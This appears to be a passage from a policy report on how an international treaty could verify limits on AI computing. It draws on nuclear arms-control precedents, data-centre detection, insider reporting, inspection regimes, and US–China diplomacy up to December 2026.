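Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually learns of data centres from company announcements, news reports and planning documents. A secret project would not willingly publish any of these. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 per cent). The earlier dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) captured only 10 to 20 per cent of existing systems. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn,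 Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15.

Small sites are the most likely to escape notice. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many below 100 megawatts. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 80,000 chips needed for 10²⁷ operations in a year would draw about 170 megawatts, as much as Horinger. The 800 chips needed for 10²⁵ operations would draw less than 2 megawatts. Satellites could therefore do a lot to verify a high limit on training runs, but much less to verify a low one.

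### Power, shipments and money

Electricity use is a second measure of the same activity. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many operations it performs, with data from meters or from grid records obtained through espionage. They cite a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected the growth was exaggerated. They expect these rough estimates to reveal only large violations. Many industries use a lot of power, so a high reading is a reason to investigate further but not proof of a violation.

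Trade records can contradict what a state tells inspectors. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Customs officials could compare a country's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres. Wasil and colleagues cite the American Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers of military equipment before and after shipment.

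Customs data, however, do not include chips made domestically, and smugglers avoid accurate paperwork. Epoch AI therefore estimates smuggling into China in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of their resale. Each smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. They overlap substantially but are not identical. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) warns that existing American laws make detailed data hard to collect.

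Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank report from the early 2010s that helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Such reporting depends on banks answering to the investigating government. A state-owned bank paying for a secret state project would have no reason to file a report.

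All these clues produce false alarms, and data centres are common enough for this to matter. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 in China alone. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is breaking a treaty, and a screening method has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it but also flags 5 per cent of the compliant sites. The method would produce about 50 false alarms, and any flagged site would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of being the violator. If a second, independent source with the same error rates also flagged the site, the chance would rise to about 25 per cent. That might justify a visit, but hardly an accusation. Baker compares this approach to pooled testing for a disease, in which doctors screen many people cheaply and save the precise test for suspected cases.

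### Insiders

An insider can reveal what a building is for, which satellite pictures can't show. Wasil and colleagues' conditions for whistleblowing include legal protection, rewards for verified information, a secure and anonymous channel, and cooperation between countries. An insider in a hostile state would also need somewhere safe to go, probably with family.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle charges that it misused customer funds, and the three people who exposed the misuse later received $83 million, a fifth of that sum. The scheme works because the regulator can fine the offender, pay the informant out of the proceeds and protect the informant's job. A regulator can do none of this when the offender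 is a foreign government that treats disclosure as treason. A treaty body would need its own reward fund and a state willing to grant informants asylum.

The American reward offer on Iran is a closer test. AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme amid diplomatic tensions* (2026) describes a reward of up to $20 million, with relocation, for information about nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel. The offer was made in November 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. According to the Associated Press, Iran has already complained about it to the IAEA and demanded that information about its programme stay confidential.

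Laws in California and the European Union now protect some AI insiders who report a company to their own authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is not clear that either law would protect an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret government project.

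The chance that someone will report a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 100 insiders each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 insiders, it would be 33 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once, so their decisions would not be independent.

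Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews, an idea they credit to Baker. Such interviews are also one of the six layers of evidence in the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues. A whistleblower has to find a way to contact the verifier, and making contact can itself arouse suspicion. When inspectors interview everyone on a schedule, or choose people at random, attending an interview doesn't suggest that someone is a whistleblower. Inspectors can also compare interviewees' answers with one another and with the developer's records. Staff at declared sites may know about colleagues or equipment that have moved elsewhere.

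Nuclear inspections offer a sobering precedent for interviews. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wide authority to interview people in nuclear programmes. Inspectors in Iraq had stronger powers under Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, which let them interview Iraqis in private, abroad if necessary, and take family members out of the country. But in January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that the people inspectors had asked to interview in Baghdad would not speak without an Iraqi official present.

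### Going to look

A visit can turn a suspicion into evidence that other governments will accept. Nuclear treaties set very different conditions for one.

| Type of visit | Where inspectors may go | How they get permission | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | Beyond the places open to routine inspection | A request to the state | Very rare |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | Listed places and, with conditions, any other location | Usually 24 hours' notice | Uranium particles found at three sites in Iran |
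| Test-ban inspection | The area of a suspected explosion | Votes from at least 30 of 51 council members | None, as the treaty is not in force |

A special inspection amounts to an accusation, which helps explain why the agency hardly ever asks for one. Access under the Additional Protocol is less politically charged because inspectors also use it for ordinary questions, but it has limits. At a place the state did not have to list, inspectors normally begin with environmental samples and do more only if those do not resolve the question. If the state cannot let them in, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them in another way, for example at a neighbouring site.

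Under the test-ban treaty, governments decide whether an inspection goes ahead. If 22 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council withhold their votes, there is no inspection, however strong the seismic evidence. This protects states from frivolous requests, but it also lets a suspected state with enough allies block an inspection.

The Additional Protocol's approach looks more useful for AI, since a large training run can finish in days, before a long political argument is settled. Inspectors could tell fairly easily whether a building held thousands of AI chips, but they could not tell from the racks what those chips had computed. A treaty could address this by requiring states to declare every large cluster, so that an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it had been used for. If the chips had already been removed, inspectors would have less evidence than in Iran, where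 traces of uranium remained.

### After a refusal or a finding

A state that refuses a visit can still face consequences. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council if it cannot verify the state's compliance, even without proof that the state has diverted nuclear material. Baker describes this principle as "guilty until verified innocent", though in practice the agency tends to wait for clear evidence of a serious violation.

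North Korea shows that detecting suspected sites may not stop a weapons programme. In 1993 it refused a special inspection of two sites where the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear waste, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council. A decade of diplomacy delayed the programme but did not end it, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

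The Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties. The IAEA can suspend technical help, ask for the return of equipment and withdraw a state's membership privileges, but these are mild punishments for a government that wants a bomb. Anything stronger is up to other states. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month later, the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors.

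States' responses can make verification worse. The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants, but the IAEA then lost track of the uranium. The United States concluded that Russia had broken the INF Treaty and eventually withdrew, which ended the limits on both sides.

If an AI treaty sent violations to the Security Council, the United States and China could veto any penalty against themselves as permanent members, and they are the two states such a treaty would most need to bind. Acting quickly would also matter more than it does with nuclear material. Inspectors who find hidden uranium can seal or remove it, but a finished AI model can be copied, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. Wasil and colleagues leave the choice of penalties to future research.

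## Getting states to accept verification

Verifiers can photograph a data centre without permission, but they need the consent of the state that controls it to count its chips or read their logs. Baker looked at how nuclear negotiators won states' consent to verification. They had to make verification effective while dealing with ten other pressures, including secrecy, cost, privacy rights, national sovereignty and a reluctance to pass new laws. States without nuclear weapons feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states eased this fear by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants.

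### Baker's argument from manageable obstacles

Baker uses this history to argue for "qualified optimism" about AI treaties. In brief, the argument has three steps:

1. The main objections to checking AI chips would be secrecy, direct cost and missing precedent.
2. States overcame each of these objections in at least one nuclear agreement.
3. Two preparations would reduce the AI versions to a similar size: private, secure and affordable hardware checks, and a limited early system that governments could easily extend.

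The second step is a weak test because it counts an obstacle as "manageable" if negotiators overcame it once, even if it caused many other negotiations to fail. The success may also have depended on the politics of the time. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were only after refusing for decades.

The third step also assumes a lot. Secrecy would be a smaller problem if researchers could check a chip's work without exposing anything else. Whether they can is the main technical question, and most of the tools are still in development. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost close to what states already accept from the IAEA, provided that a violation needs thousands of chips. Building verification features into chips would also cost money, and using them might slow the chips down. Baker thinks research "could theoretically" reduce the expense and the slowdown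 enough, but does not estimate either.

### How inspectors worked close to secrets

Nuclear negotiators had many ways to protect secrets. Host states examined inspectors' equipment when it arrived and escorted the inspectors throughout the visit. Some surveillance cameras made recordings but sent no live pictures abroad. When New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the hosts opened its front end but laid a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could see how many warheads there were but not their design.

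*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that American monitors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Neither group went inside the factories. START I also let either side suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis.

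Baker cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. The agency was reporting on its own record, but governments had strong reason to complain about any leak they knew of.

The cover on the missile worked because it hid the shape, which was secret, and inspectors needed only a number. With AI, the evidence is harder to separate from the secrets. To confirm that a training run obeyed the rules, an inspector may need to know something about its code, its data and the amount of computing it used, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

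### From satellites to missile bases

Baker's second preparation, an early system that states can extend, matches how nuclear verification grew. After relying on satellites in the 1970s, the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones, which mattered more to both. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, grew during the 1960s to cover all of a state's declared facilities, and after the discovery in Iraq extended to undeclared ones in many states. Short-notice inspections are now an important part of the system, although governments in the early years would have considered them "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty", according to an agency history that Baker quotes.

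The growth was slow and sometimes reversed. A 2002 treaty on strategic weapons had no verification measures of its own and relied on those in START I where they applied. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify the treaty without START I.

A weak first agreement can also stay weak. Baker found that the IAEA improved fastest through changes that needed only a majority vote, such as bringing new technology into inspections. Changes that each state had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. Baker therefore wants the first AI verification system to have flexible powers, though some nuclear negotiators opposed flexibility because they feared that states would use it to weaken safeguards. Slow progress is another difficulty. The superpowers took 19 years to move from satellite monitoring to inspections of long-range missiles, whereas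 Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

### When access exposes too much

Baker's precedents are all agreements that states reached. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states usually reach none. They model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that might monitor it. If we ignore a small discount for delay, the first state keeps to an agreement when:

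chance that cheating comes to light × value of the rewards for complying ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of arming

The rival discovers cheating either when the arming succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or when it detects the attempt beforehand. Suppose that arming costs 0.5 units, success brings a gain of 20, and the rewards for complying are worth 3. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded to deter arming. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, the rival needs an 80 per cent chance of detection.

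This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspectors learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. Above that maximum, the government would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, a deal is always possible when this trade-off is absent, however tempting it is to cheat.

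They find the trade-off in several real negotiations. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed CIA agents in earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how poor its defences were.

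The INF talks are the main example of a trade-off that eased. American negotiators first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place, but the US government eventually decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. It then proposed giving inspectors access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

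This partly supports Baker, since better-designed checks did help produce a treaty. But the Soviet leadership also had to change its mind, and new sensors can't guarantee such a change. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary.

One weakness of the 2019 study is that it measures the trade-off largely by what officials said about it, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite espionage. Still, Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when civilian and military activity look alike and when a site holds other secrets, and both conditions fit AI well. A large computing cluster can serve paying customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

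### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted any complete test ban to include visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

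The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revived the offer in December 1962, in reply to a proposal that the Americans denied making. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections during informal talks held without an interpreter. Dean insisted that the figure was eight to ten. In a letter published by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy told Khrushchev that eight to ten was already a large concession, since Washington had previously wanted twelve to twenty.

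By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections, and Moscow would consider only two or three. In July Khrushchev refused to allow any. The treaty the two powers signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have needed inspections.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number of visits, three or seven, came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose instruments left 70 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test. Three visits chosen at random would have a 4 per cent chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Neither offers much assurance unless analysts can first narrow the list. If AI negotiators reach a similar deadlock,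 they may also settle for limiting only what they can check from outside.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. The example is a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each side some warning of what the other was doing, without capping anything.

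Even this would reveal more than intended. Records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially if analysts combined them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. A rival could also store the records and study them again with better AI, which would make cheating easier to detect but also extract more secrets. A government that fears this will hand over less data, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

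Domestic politics has added requirements to a nuclear treaty before. Baker reports that New START requires both sides to share data from missile test flights because some American senators insisted on it. The chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought the data was no longer necessary for verification.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes "filterability". Verifiers should be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks only in six narrow verification tasks. No AI agreement has yet tested Daley's reasoning about the cycle, either. If methods of hiding secrets improve faster than methods of inferring them, better technology could make agreement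 easier after all.

Daley also warns that a state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to let its rival monitor it, though two states that expect to stay roughly level may both value some warning of each other's progress. Coe and Vaynman's model is more hopeful, because with good enough monitoring a deal remains possible even if the new weapon would be decisive. However, the model treats arming as a cost that both sides would like to avoid. Companies and governments expect to profit from more capable AI, so restraint would mean giving up income as well as military power.

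### Whether to build the tools first

Panda and McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad, though they accept that technology also held it back. They expect the same with AI. Supporters of early work on verification often emphasize technology instead. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, argues that nuclear rivals could not agree on limits until somebody had built the means to verify them.

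Each view fits some of the history. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. The 1963 failure had more to do with how much doubt and how much spying each government would tolerate.

The disagreement matters less in practice because Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start now, even if a political opening looks unlikely. They propose an exchange between verification experts and describe definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)". An AI treaty would need plenty of both. For example, Daley asks how verifiers should count a training run that a developer splits among several companies or countries.

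Nuclear arms control has precedents for doing the technical work early. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later went into the comprehensive test ban's verification system. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Daley thinks AI researchers need much shorter cycles and suggests they begin with national or unofficial exercises.

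In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) answers the secrecy objection by arguing that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a computer program in advance to make sure it reports only the agreed result. Harack thinks existing confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, is probably good enough for commercial AI, but admits that relying on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China might be "foolhardy".

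Harack's stronger version uses a neutral data centre that both sides supervise. The developer first records a digital fingerprint of each computation. Later it brings the data to the neutral centre, where the fingerprint is used to confirm that nobody has swapped the data. The verifier then runs its tests. The verifier can also keep the tests secret, so that the developer cannot tailor its answers to them. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

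Companies are already testing some verification tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI. Amodo builds such tools, so it stands to benefit from that support. Its pilot monitors the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia chips and reruns some of their computations. Lucid Computing, another company, has set up a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Those failures should be especially useful, since a method that resists ordinary hackers may still not withstand an attack by a great power.

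### What the treaty data show

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days analysing treaty datasets from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Two of the resulting studies are relevant to who should inspect AI and how deeply.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves for 95 per cent of the mechanisms, and international institutions supplied the inspectors for 4.9 per cent. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors for 47.4 per cent. These percentages match 3 mechanisms out of 61 and 18 out of 38, so classifying a few mechanisms differently would noticeably change the comparison. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

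They recommend a new multilateral organisation for AI, with continuous monitoring and on-site inspections to investigate anomalies. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. Staffing could be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

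In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements on verification intensity, from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables, such as how many mechanisms a treaty has, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
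| Treaty on Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons are very dangerous, yet their treaty has almost the weakest verification in the table. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such cases better than danger does. The superpowers accepted strict checks because each had the same incentive and ability to demand them from the other.

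That only loosely supports Panda and McKeon. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores themselves, although their online tool lets users change them. The scores also measure how demanding the rules are, not how often inspectors catch cheating. The Iran deal scored almost as high as the superpower treaties, although it had several parties and unequal obligations.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

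Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the lapse of New START in February 2026 mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up. It doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three major nuclear powers, but is more hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear forces. It thinks that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and that people therefore overstate the danger of AI changing too fast for an agreement to keep up.

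China and the United States have begun to talk about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted terms do not mention verification.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI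 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

By early December neither Washington nor Beijing had announced any verification terms. They have not yet announced a limit on AI that a verifier could measure, whereas the superpowers had agreed on numbers of missiles to count when they began verifying by satellite in 1972.
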